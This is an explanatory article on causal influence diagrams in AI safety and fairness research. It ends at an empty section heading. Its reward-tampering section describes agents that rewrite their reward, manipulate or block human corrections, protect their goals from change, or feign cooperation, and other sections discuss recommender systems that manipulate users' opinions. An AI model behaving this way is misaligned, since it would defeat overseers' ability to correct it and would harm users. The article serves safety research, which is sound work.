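# Uses of causal influence diagrams beyond the analysis of agent incentives

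## What a causal influence diagram is

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the choices an agent makes, the reward those choices earn, and the other facts that affect the outcome. Its arrows show which facts causally affect which others, and what information the agent has when it chooses. The agent can be a person, though most recent work concerns machine-learning systems. Researchers at DeepMind, soon joined by colleagues at the University of Oxford, began developing the diagrams in 2019 as a tool for AI safety. They wanted to work out from a planned training setup what the trained system would have reason to do. Among other things, they hoped to catch reward tampering, where an agent raises its reward by changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task.

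Researchers later used the same formalism to define intention, deception and agency, to study unfair predictions, and to prove theorems about what a capable agent must know. All of this work rests on a few definitions, most of which predate the safety work. The diagrams came from decision analysis, and the meaning of their arrows from the statistical theory of causation.

### From advising people to predicting machines

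Influence diagrams (without the "causal") began as a tool for decision analysts, who help people make hard choices under uncertainty. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, a note in *Decision Analysis*, they were first applied in 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf meant to value information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The usual tool, a decision tree, gives every possible sequence of events its own branch, and the Gulf had far too many scenarios for that. An influence diagram gives each uncertain quantity a single node. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the method in a 1981 technical report, usually cited in a 1984 version. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, introduced the report's first archival publication and saw communication as the diagrams' main strength, since people with no training in the subject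 could read and question them.

A vacation example from Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* shows how influence diagrams work. A woman must choose a vacation activity. Her satisfaction depends on the activity and the weather, so arrows run from both to satisfaction. The weather also affects the long-range forecast, so another arrow runs from weather to forecast. She will see the forecast before she has to put down a deposit, so an arrow runs from forecast to activity. This arrow is an information link, which means only that she will know the forecast when she chooses, and she is free to ignore it. If the analyst deletes the link and solves the problem again, the drop in her best expected satisfaction is what the forecast is worth to her. Adding a link from weather to activity gives an upper limit on what any information about the weather could be worth.

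The woman in this example knows what she wants and needs help finding the best choice. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) applied the same mathematics to a different question in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for information links they could delete, because a diagram with fewer links is faster to solve. The 2019 paper instead uses the links to study the agent. Suppose a designer knows a system's training objective and roughly how the parts of its environment affect one another. If training works, the system will behave in a way that comes close to maximizing that objective, so the designer can tell roughly how it will behave by solving the decision problem. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) described this change as "We invert the perspective" in *Agent Incentives*, the paper that gave the framework its standard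 form.

When a diagram is used to predict a machine's behavior rather than to advise a person, the prediction is only as good as the assumption that the machine optimizes well. A diagram used for advice is useful even if the person reasons badly, and arguably most useful then. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues conceded that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defended it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. The analyst must also know the graph, which is easier when the analyst is the designer, because many of the arrows follow from how the designer builds the agent and its objective.

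### Structural causal models

To say what an arrow means, the CID literature uses the structural causal model, a construction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has four ingredients:

- a set of endogenous variables, the quantities the modeler cares about;
- a set of exogenous variables, one for each endogenous variable, which stand for everything the model leaves out;
- a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from its own exogenous variable;
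- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

The functions must not form a loop. All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables, so once their values are fixed, every other value can be calculated.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Whether the lecture is online, $L$, affects attendance, $A$, and both affect the students' test performance, $T$. An intervention, written $do(L = l)$, replaces the function that normally sets $L$ with the constant $l$ and leaves every other function unchanged. Attendance under that intervention is $A_l$, the "potential response" of attendance. It can differ from the attendance observed when the lecture happens to be online. If the lecturer tends to go online during flu outbreaks, online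 lectures and low attendance will coincide partly because of the flu, and $A_l$ excludes that part of the association.

A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with another function that need not be constant. In recent work it often represents a change of circumstances between training and use. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about weather reports. Temperatures in its reports average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C. Moving the system to a hotter country is a soft intervention on the temperature measurement, which then averages 20°C with a standard deviation of 4°C.

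Potential responses can also be nested, which gives a nested counterfactual. For example, $T_{A_l}$ is the test performance that would result if the lecture stayed offline but attendance was what it would have been with the lecture online. Computing it takes two passes, with the exogenous variables held at the same values in both. The first pass sets the lecture online and computes attendance. The second sets the lecture back to offline, fixes attendance at the value from the first pass, and computes test performance. Comparing $T_{A_l}$ with $T$ shows how much of the lecture's effect goes through attendance. Much of the later theory consists of choosing the right nested counterfactual.

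### Adding an agent

A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a structural causal model by sorting the nodes into three kinds. Decision nodes, usually squares, are what the agent chooses. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, are what it tries to maximize. All other nodes are chance nodes, drawn as circles. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence, and an arrow into a decision node, often dotted, is an information link. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, first illustrates this with the smallest case from reinforcement learning, which has four nodes: a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The first state and the action influence the next state, which determines the reward. The information link from the first state to the action means that the agent sees the first state when it chooses the action.

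Most of the information in a causal influence diagram is in its missing arrows. In the weather-report case, sunshine affects the measurements in the report, but nobody measures sunshine directly, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the system's answer. It also has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers cannot see the sunshine and so cannot grade answers against it. An arrow that is present means only that an influence is possible.

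The CID is only the graph. Calculating anything also requires functions and probabilities, so Carey and colleagues introduced the structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim"), which consists of a CID, exogenous variables, their distribution, and a function for every node except the decision. The agent supplies the decision's function, called its policy, which turns what the agent observes into a decision and may use a separate exogenous variable if the agent randomizes. Adding a policy makes the SCIM an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and nested counterfactuals apply directly. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes. Because the SCIM leaves the policy unspecified, one can add or remove information links and ask what the agent would then do without rewriting any other function.

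These definitions cover one agent making one decision. This is enough for supervised learning, and for much of reinforcement learning if the choice of a whole policy counts as the decision. There are also extensions to several agents.

A result that uses only the graph holds for every SCIM on that graph, so a designer can rely on it without knowing the probabilities. Such a result can rule out an incentive or leave it possible, but it does not measure the incentive's strength.

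### What the graph reveals about information

Much of the theory depends on whether learning one variable would reveal anything new about another, given what the agent already observes. A test called d-separation uses the graph to determine this. It checks whether the observed variables block every path between the two variables, where a path may run along or against the arrows. How a node in the middle of a path affects blocking depends on the arrows around it, and Shachter's chapter gives an everyday example of each arrangement.

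In a chain, all the arrows point in the same direction. For example, yesterday's stock value affects today's, which affects tomorrow's. Yesterday's value is informative about tomorrow's only if we don't already know today's, because observing the middle variable blocks the chain.

In a fork, the middle node is a common cause, and observing it also blocks the path. For example, if a coin may be lopsided, early spins give evidence about later ones because they all reflect the same lopsidedness. Someone who already knew exactly how lopsided the coin was would learn nothing more about later spins from the early ones.

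A collider is the reverse of a fork, with two arrows meeting at a common effect. Observing that effect opens the path between its causes, whereas observing the common cause in a fork blocks the path between its effects. For example, a visitor to a friend's house may be catching a cold or may be allergic to cats. These possibilities are independent until she sneezes, but then evidence for one counts against the other. If she notices scratches on the furniture, a cat becomes more likely, which makes an allergy more likely and a cold less likely. A collider blocks a path as long as neither it nor anything downstream of it is observed.

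If the observations block every path between two variables, the variables are d-separated, which means they are independent given those observations for any functions and probabilities attached to the graph. If some path stays open, almost every choice of probabilities makes the variables dependent given the observations.

The running example in the 2019 paper applies the test to an agent, a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count. The estimate connects to fitness by a path that runs back through the step count to physical activity, then forward to fitness. The system observes the step count, which is the middle of a chain on that path, so the path is closed and an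 optimal policy can ignore the estimate. The step count itself connects to fitness through physical activity, which is unobserved, so that path is open and the step count is useful to the system.

### Why the arrows must be causal

The arrows need not be causal for questions about information alone. Shachter compares two networks for a vehicle with a fuel gauge. In one, the state of the tank determines both the gauge reading and whether the mission succeeds. In the other, an arrow runs from the gauge to the tank and another from the tank to the mission. The two encode exactly the same independences, so a driver who only reads the gauge can use either. But if someone pushes the needle to "full", the first network correctly implies that the tank is unaffected, while the second implies that the tank fills.

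Questions about an agent's incentives are of this second sort, about what would happen if something changed. In the older literature on influence diagrams, David Heckerman and Shachter proposed a causal condition that requires anything a decision affects to be downstream of that decision in the graph. In the appendix to the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues use two pairs of diagrams to show that this condition is too weak.

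In a simplified version of their first pair, a decision $D$ is 0 or 1, and a variable $X$ copies it. The utility $U$ copies $X$ in one diagram, while in the other it copies $D$ directly and there is no arrow from $X$ to $U$. Under any policy, $D$, $X$ and $U$ take the same value, so the two diagrams have identical joint distributions, and both meet the older condition. But only the first gives the agent an incentive to control $X$, because there $X$ is its means of getting utility. In the second, $X$ is a by-product that does not affect utility. Observing the agent under different policies would not distinguish the diagrams; to do that, one would have to change $X$ by some means other than $D$.

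Their second pair does the same for what an agent responds to, by reversing one arrow upstream of the decision. In both cases, the agent observes $X$ and acts on it. If $Y$ is random and determines $X$, changing $Y$ changes the decision. If $X$ is random and determines $Y$ instead, changing $Y$ doesn't affect what the agent sees, so the decision stays the same. The two cases again have exactly the same distribution.

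So all the arrows in a CID must be causal, including those upstream of the decision, and this demands more of the modeler. Heckerman and Shachter had objected to Pearl's approach because it is sometimes unclear what an intervention would mean, as with an intervention on a person's sex. The objection has some force, especially in work on discrimination, where variables like sex are at issue.

### An invented example: political posts

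The following example uses the graph from *Agent Incentives* with invented numbers. A recommender shows a user one post $D$, either political or apolitical. The post affects the user's opinion $O$, which ends up polarized or neutral, and the post and opinion together determine whether the user clicks. The utility $U$ is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise.

| Post shown | Chance that the user becomes polarized | Chance of a click if polarized | Chance of a click if neutral |
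|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Apolitical | 0 | does not arise | 0.6 |

A complete SCIM would need a number in the empty cell, but nothing below depends on it.

An apolitical post leaves the user neutral and gets 0.6 clicks on average. A political post gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from users it polarizes and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 from the rest, for a total of 0.82, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

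The nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$, where $d$ is the apolitical post, shows how much of that 0.82 depends on changing the user's mind. In the first pass, the user sees the apolitical post, and the resulting opinion is always neutral. In the second pass, the user sees the political post while their opinion is held at neutral. Neutral users click on political posts half the time, so the expected value of $U_{O_d}$ is 0.5.

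Polarization therefore adds 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32 clicks per political post. It is also the only reason to show political posts, because with opinions held at neutral they get 0.5 clicks against 0.6 for apolitical ones. The recommender doesn't need to represent opinions or polarization, since a learning algorithm that only counts clicks would arrive at the same policy. The safety literature calls the gap between 0.82 and 0.5 an instrumental control incentive, here on the user's opinion.

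The example also shows a weakness in the formalism. Suppose a user saw a political post, became polarized and clicked. Would the same user have clicked if the post had left them neutral? A SCIM must give an answer, but that answer depends on details that no data could settle. Suppose the exogenous variable behind the click is a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and a polarized user clicks on a political post when the number is 9 or less. If a neutral user clicks when it is 5 or less, the answer is yes with probability 5/9. If a neutral user clicks when it is 6 or more, the answer is yes with probability 4/9. Both rules reproduce every figure in the table. The statistician Philip Dawid, who described a forerunner of the SCIM in 2002, criticized deterministic functions because they force modelers to specify relationships they may know nothing about, and this arbitrary choice can change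 the answer to a counterfactual question. The average of 0.5 is the same under either rule, but the probability that this particular user would have clicked depends on which rule the modeler chooses.

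## The incentives an agent has, and the safety program built on them

The instrumental control incentive in the political-posts example is one of four properties that Everitt and colleagues defined in *Agent Incentives*. The others are value of information, response incentives and value of control. Each property is defined in terms of a full SCIM and has a graphical criterion that needs only the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that each criterion is sound (it never rules out a property that can occur) and complete (it rules out every case that the graph alone can rule out).

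Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate all four with the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He cares about how green the grass gets, which depends on the weather and the watering. Before deciding, he sees a forecast, which depends on the weather, and he sees whether his newspaper has arrived.

### What an agent would like to know, and what it responds to

A variable has value of information if observing it before deciding would raise the best achievable expected utility. As in the vacation example, the test compares the best results with and without the information link. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, since a link from one of them would create a loop. For Mr Jones, the newspaper has no value of information, but the forecast does, and so does the weather itself, although he can't see it.

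The graphical criterion uses d-separation. A variable can have value of information if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, it is still d-connected to some utility node that the decision can influence. Otherwise, the variable is independent of every such utility node whatever the agent has seen and whatever it does, so knowing it could never make a different decision better. This makes the criterion sound, which researchers had known since around 1998.

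Everitt and colleagues proved completeness later, in 2019. This required showing that for every open path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the variable worth knowing. Paths with colliders are the hard part. Suppose an agent must guess how coin $Y$ landed, and it observes only whether $Y$ matches a second coin, $X$. Neither this observation nor $X$ alone gives any information about $Y$, but together they determine it, so observing $X$ as well would raise the agent's chance of guessing right from 1/2 to 1.

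An observation the agent already has is called requisite if it meets the criterion. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations leaves the minimal reduction of the graph. In Mr Jones's case, this means deleting the link from the newspaper.

All nonrequisite links can be deleted at once, because some optimal policy ignores every nonrequisite observation. Carey and colleagues show that if each of two variables is d-separated from a third given the other, then the pair together is d-separated from it as well. Observations that are merely worthless given the others cannot always be dropped together. If Mr Jones reads two websites that always repeat the same forecast, either one is worthless to him given the other, but with neither he would be guessing. The criterion counts both websites as requisite because it depends only on the graph, where each has an open path to the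 grass through the weather.

A variable $X$ has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on $X$ changes the agent's decision in some circumstances. The agent keeps the same policy during the intervention. Mr Jones has a response incentive on the forecast, and also on the weather, because different weather would change the forecast and so change whether he waters.

The criterion is a directed path from $X$ to the decision in the minimal reduction. If no such path exists, changes in $X$ either never reach the decision or reach it only through observations that some optimal policy ignores. If one exists, we can choose functions that pass changes in $X$ to a requisite observation and make every optimal policy depend on that observation.

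A variable can have either value of information or a response incentive without the other. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken, so the pilot can't respond to altitude even though it would be well worth knowing. Conversely, if Mr Jones could see the weather directly, learning the season would add nothing, so the season would have no value of information. He would still respond to the season, because a different season would bring different weather and he would water differently.

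### What an agent would like to control, and what it can

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the rule that sets it. Formally, some soft intervention on the variable must raise the agent's maximum expected utility, with the agent free to adapt its policy. A soft intervention replaces the original rule with a new one that may use only the variable's own parents as inputs.

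The criterion for value of control is a directed path from the variable to a utility node in the minimal reduction. Influence travels only forward along arrows, so controlling a variable without a directed path to a utility node doesn't change the utility. If every such path runs through a nonrequisite observation, controlling the variable doesn't help either, because the agent can do just as well without that observation. Mr Jones has value of control over the weather because it affects the grass. He also has it over the forecast, which affects the grass only through his decision, because he could make the forecast more accurate.

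As a prediction of behavior, value of control includes too much. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns on the next move, even if it had no way to bring that about. They therefore defined a narrower property, now called an instrumental control incentive, for variables that the agent can actually influence. There is one on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, the agent could face some situation $o$ (a set of observed values) and some alternative decision $d$ such that

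$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

The left-hand side uses a nested counterfactual, in which the agent makes its usual decision but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

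The graphical criterion is a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If the first half of the path is missing, $X_d$ always equals $X$, and if the second half is missing, changing $X$ can't change the utility. To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are 0. The agent's best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1, but if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would be 0.

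The recommender's graph has such a path, from the post to the user's opinion to the click, so an incentive is possible. The recommender observes nothing, and its only optimal policy is to show political posts. If $d$ is the apolitical post, the left side of the formula is 0.5 and the right side is 0.82, so the incentive exists. Opinion also has value of control, because a recommender that could set opinions directly would polarize every user and get at least 0.9 clicks per post.

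The formula tests only whether the two sides differ, so an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable even when its effect on that variable lowers its utility. Suppose polarized users click on political posts 50% of the time and neutral users 90% of the time, while apolitical posts get only 0.4 clicks. Political posts are still the better choice, with 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 clicks, but holding opinions neutral would raise this to 0.9. By the definition, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though polarizing users reduces its clicks. The direction of the difference shows whether the effect helps the agent.

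Carey and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive by rewarding it for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinion, instead of for actual clicks. This cuts the arrow from the influenced opinion to the utility. With the original numbers, the redesigned recommender would get a reward of 0.5 for a political post and 0.6 for an apolitical one, so it would switch to apolitical posts. As a result, actual clicks would fall from 0.82 to 0.6 per post.

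### What the program set out to do

Finding an unwanted path and then cutting it was the basic method of the safety program. Its aims appear in the researchers' statements between 2019 and 2022:

- **Predicting behavior from the training setup.** Carey and colleagues wanted to judge whether "a whole training regime" was likely to produce bad models, instead of examining trained models one at a time.
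- **Finding unwanted incentives and comparing proposals.** *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) offered the diagrams as a common language for the main proposals in the field, to bring out their hidden assumptions and differences.
- **Redesigning the setup.** Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, wanted design principles clear enough that "we don't have to guess which agents are safe". By 2022 the group was working on a general recipe, described in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, for training an agent to ignore chosen effects of its actions.
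- **Extending the theory to many decisions and agents.** The first 2019 paper carried the label "Part I" and promised a second part on this. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues still listed it as work in progress.

The diagrams were intended from the start for studying unfairness as well as safety. The abstract of the first 2019 paper gives an example of each: a reinforcement learning agent that should not take control of its reward mechanism, and a system for screening job applications that should not use the applicants' ethnicity. Later work found an exact link between response incentives and a formal standard called counterfactual fairness.

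In late 2020 Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded a working group to pursue this work. FHI listed four papers from the group's early period. One examined how different learning algorithms react when people interrupt an agent or override its actions. Another, on reward tampering, was the program's most detailed application to a safety problem.

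### Reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked when an agent would gain by tampering with its reward. The philosophy journal *Synthese* published their paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, in 2021. Reward tampering can take three forms.

The first form is wireheading, where the agent rewrites the program that computes its reward, or that program's output. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The second is feedback tampering. Designers often train a reward function on human feedback, and the agent may influence the people giving that feedback or block their corrections. Wireheading and feedback tampering both change the reward function. The third form, input tampering, leaves the reward function intact but gives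 it false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

To model the first two, the paper separates the reward function that the designers intend from the one the agent's software implements at each time step. The agent receives $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the implemented reward function. An action can then affect a later reward along a path through the state, as the designers want, or along a path through $\Theta_t$. By the control criterion, the path through $\Theta_t$ makes tampering a possible incentive.

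A small grid world makes this concrete. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects it. There are also two tiles that control the reward for rocks and for diamonds, and the agent can flip either between −1 and +1 by standing on it. The paper works out what an optimal agent of each design would do:

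| Agent | Reward function it uses to judge the future | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Whichever one is in place at the time | Sets both rewards to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward-function, plans for its own later changes | The present one | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current-reward-function, ignores its own later changes | The present one | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and collects diamonds |
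| Direct learning | The intended one, which it must infer | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then pursues what it has learned |
| Counterfactual reward function | The one the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts that this would reward diamonds, and collects them |

The second and third agents both use current-reward-function optimization, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007. When planning, such an agent scores every future state with its current reward function. This removes the arrow from later reward functions to the reward it is maximizing, so rewriting the function no longer directly increases that reward. But the agent may change its goals midway. It might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds.

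An agent that foresees a change to its reward function has a new reason to protect its present function from correction, because its next function will determine its next action, which affects the states it cares about now. The third agent lacks this incentive because it plans as though its present function would govern all its future actions. But it also has no reason to seek out or prepare for corrections, or to protect a good reward function from accidental damage.

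Even these results need assumptions, which the diagram shows as missing arrows. One assumption is that the reward function is private, so it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it intends to cooperate.

The last two rows of the table are forms of uninfluenceable reward learning. The direct learner treats the intended reward function as a fixed, hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Falsifying the evidence would not change the fact, so the diagram has no arrow from the feedback to the reward. The agent can plan ahead for what it might learn, which current-reward-function agents can't. But it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify how feedback relates to it, and if the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction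 as uninformative. The counterfactual version avoids that problem if the agent can learn how the user behaves, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both versions can take a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with a reason to get more information. The paper mentions that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

The main remedy for input tampering is a model-based utility function, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. In a second version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and this is its best strategy if the reward depends on the camera image. Hibbard's proposal removes the arrow from the image to the reward and computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that knows it has taped up a picture doesn't believe there is a diamond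 there, so the picture doesn't increase its reward.

But the reward function must now interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent's model changes from one to the other, a fixed reward function will encourage the opposite behavior. As before, an agent that foresees such changes may resist updates to its model, while one that ignores them will not. The observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task, or the beliefs will contain nothing to reward.

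Most of these remedies existed before the diagrams. The causal analysis added a common explanation of why they work and a list of the assumptions each one requires. It did not show that they work in trained systems, and Everitt and colleagues named practical algorithms and experiments as the next step. Removing the incentive to tamper also does not help if the reward function describes the task poorly.

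### Influence without an incentive

The AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised the best-known objection to the program in *Counterfactual control incentives*. They examined the redesigned recommender and argued that removing an incentive in this way may leave the manipulation in place.

Their example is a mobile game that matches new players with opponents and earns money when players buy weapons. A sword and a mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. If a new player loses to a skilled opponent with a mace, the player comes to overrate maces and buys one. To remove the incentive to distort players' rankings of weapons, the designer rewards the system for the purchases it predicts players would make if their original rankings never changed.

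However, a match against a mace also teaches the player something about how to use one. The system therefore has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still ranked it level with the sword. No such player appears in its data, because every match against a mace changes both the player's skill and their ranking of the weapons. The redesign works if the system uses a model in which the changed ranking leads to mace purchases. But a model in which the new skill leads to them fits the data equally well, and with that model the system keeps matching players against maces exactly as before.

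If the expensive weapon were a flashy sword instead, both opponents would teach the same skills and the redesign would succeed. Armstrong and Gorman expect the harder case to be typical, because variables in the real world tend to carry information about one another. More data might not help much, because any players who kept their original ranking would be unusual, perhaps artists who buy maces for their looks, and the system would base its treatment of everyone on them.

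In a reply under the post, the framework's developers agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect. They had just added the word "instrumental" to the concept's name for this reason. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than side effects, since the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The developers granted that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there.

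A system can meet the criterion and still have large side effects, as the recommender shows. If neutral users clicked on political posts 70% of the time instead of 50%, the redesigned recommender would prefer political posts to apolitical ones even with opinions held at neutral. It would polarize 80% of its users without any incentive to do so. The new name is a fair answer to this, provided readers understand that an agent can cause an effect it has no incentive to cause.

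Second, Armstrong questions whether a designer can build the redesigned objective. A SCIM specifies what a player with the new skill and the old ranking would buy, but data from ordinary play don't give a learning system that answer. Carey and colleagues had themselves warned that removing an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy. The designer would need a way to change skill without changing ranking, such as a tutorial that teaches players to use a mace without first defeating them with one.

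In another comment on the post, the researcher Koen Holtman gave a case where the redesign does reduce manipulation. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click on each cat post with probability 50%. They click on the first panda post with probability 40%, but if they do, they become fond of pandas and click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn just under 1. The redesigned agent assumes that the user's opinion of pandas will stay the same, so it shows cat posts. Holtman concluded that the method makes an agent invest too little in manipulation, which is useful, but that "suppresses the incentive" describes it better than "removes".

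### Limits of the criteria

Even without proxies, a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their work on reward tampering. If polarized and neutral users were equally likely to click on political posts, the recommender's graph would still contain the path through opinion, but both sides of the formula would be equal, so there would be no incentive. This limitation matters most in complicated environments. When nearly everything affects nearly everything else, few arrows are missing, so the criteria rule out very little.

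The definitions also refer to optimal policies, and how much this matters for real agents depends on the incentive. The proof by Carey and colleagues that a missing path excludes an instrumental control incentive holds for any policy, optimal or not, because an agent can't gain through a variable that it can't influence or that doesn't affect its utility. Excluding a response incentive shows only that some optimal policy ignores the variable, so a real agent might still respond to it. For example, Mr Jones might water his lawn whenever the newspaper arrives because he is superstitious.

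A more serious problem arises if a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it on. The diagram's utility node then describes the wrong objective, and an analysis of the diagram may rule out incentives that the system has. The reward-tampering paper sets this possibility aside and covers only the objective used in training.

Finally, the criteria, like the framework, apply only to one agent making one decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that a whole policy can be treated as that decision only when there is one agent, and that the analysis then no longer shows which of the agent's decisions an incentive belongs to. The alternative is to hold the other decisions fixed, although in reality they often adapt.

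Their example of what can go wrong is actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the actor, chooses actions to get high scores from another, the critic. The critic's score for an action doesn't depend on the action's actual effects, so the graph has no path from the actor's decision through the state of the world to the actor's utility. By the single-decision criterion, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to give scores that predict the real reward, so the actor chooses actions as if it were trying to control the state.

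The group later found a complete criterion for value of information when one agent makes several decisions, provided that the agent remembers enough of what it knew and did earlier. Progress on several agents up to 2021 was mostly in solving games. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a store sets a price based on its stock, and a customer decides whether to buy. A multi-agent diagram shows that one can solve the customer's decision separately for each price. The standard game tree doesn't show this, because the customer doesn't know the store's stock. A general theory of incentives for several agents was still a goal. It can't simply reuse the single-agent definitions, because extra information can leave an agent worse off if its opponents know it has the information and act more cautiously.

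## Fairness and effects along chosen paths

Restricting the analysis to one agent and one decision loses little when the agent is a system that makes predictions about people. The prediction is the decision, its accuracy is the utility, and facts about the person are chance nodes. A designer can then ask whether training gives the system an incentive to treat people differently because of a sensitive attribute such as race or gender.

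Fairness researchers published the main causal definitions of fairness in 2017 and 2018, before causal influence diagrams came along. They used ordinary structural causal models and a construction that Pearl had described in 2001. Causal influence diagrams added the training objective to the same graph as the data, so a designer can work out before training which kinds of unfairness the most accurate predictor would have.

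### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let $A$ be the sensitive attribute, $X$ the person's other observed traits, and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for all values of these variables and every alternative $a'$,

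$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid X = x, A = a).$$

To compute the right-hand side, we first use what we know about the person to infer their exogenous variables. We then set the attribute to $a'$ and recalculate everything downstream, including any traits in $X$ that the attribute affects. We therefore compare a woman with the man she would have been, whose résumé might differ from hers.

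A predictor is always counterfactually fair if none of its inputs are downstream of the protected attribute, because changing the attribute then changes none of the inputs. Surprisingly, this means a predictor could use a mother's race and still be counterfactually fair with respect to her child's race, since the mother's race is upstream of the child's. Kusner and colleagues reply that the fault in such a case lies in the list of protected attributes, which should also include the mother's race.

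The same case shows how counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. A predictor based on the mother's race could be counterfactually fair but badly violate demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes an earlier paper, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, on how closely the two are related in general.

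Leaving the protected attribute out of a predictor's inputs does not make the predictor fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accident rates from the color of a car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses only the color will overcharge members of that race. If it also uses race, and the relationships are linear, it can subtract the effect of race on the choice of car and use the remainder as evidence of aggressive driving.

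In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues connected this definition to response incentives, using the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their graph, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and the quality of education affects the student's grade. Gender affects only the prediction, through its information link.

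Race and gender are both upstream of the prediction, so the 2017 test does not rule out unfairness on either. But gender does not help predict grades, so its link is nonrequisite and is removed in the minimal reduction. The path from race through the high school remains, so the graph allows a response incentive on race but not on gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. The university should therefore expect an accurate predictor to be unfair by race, while unfairness by gender would be a failure of training.

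The proposed redesign removes the predictor's access to the high school, so no path leads from race to the prediction. Race now has value of information, which it lacked when the predictor could see the school. If another input were correlated with race, the predictor would have an incentive to use it. Another drawback is that the only remaining input in this small graph is gender, which is uninformative, so the best policy is to predict the same grade for everyone.

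### Fair and unfair paths

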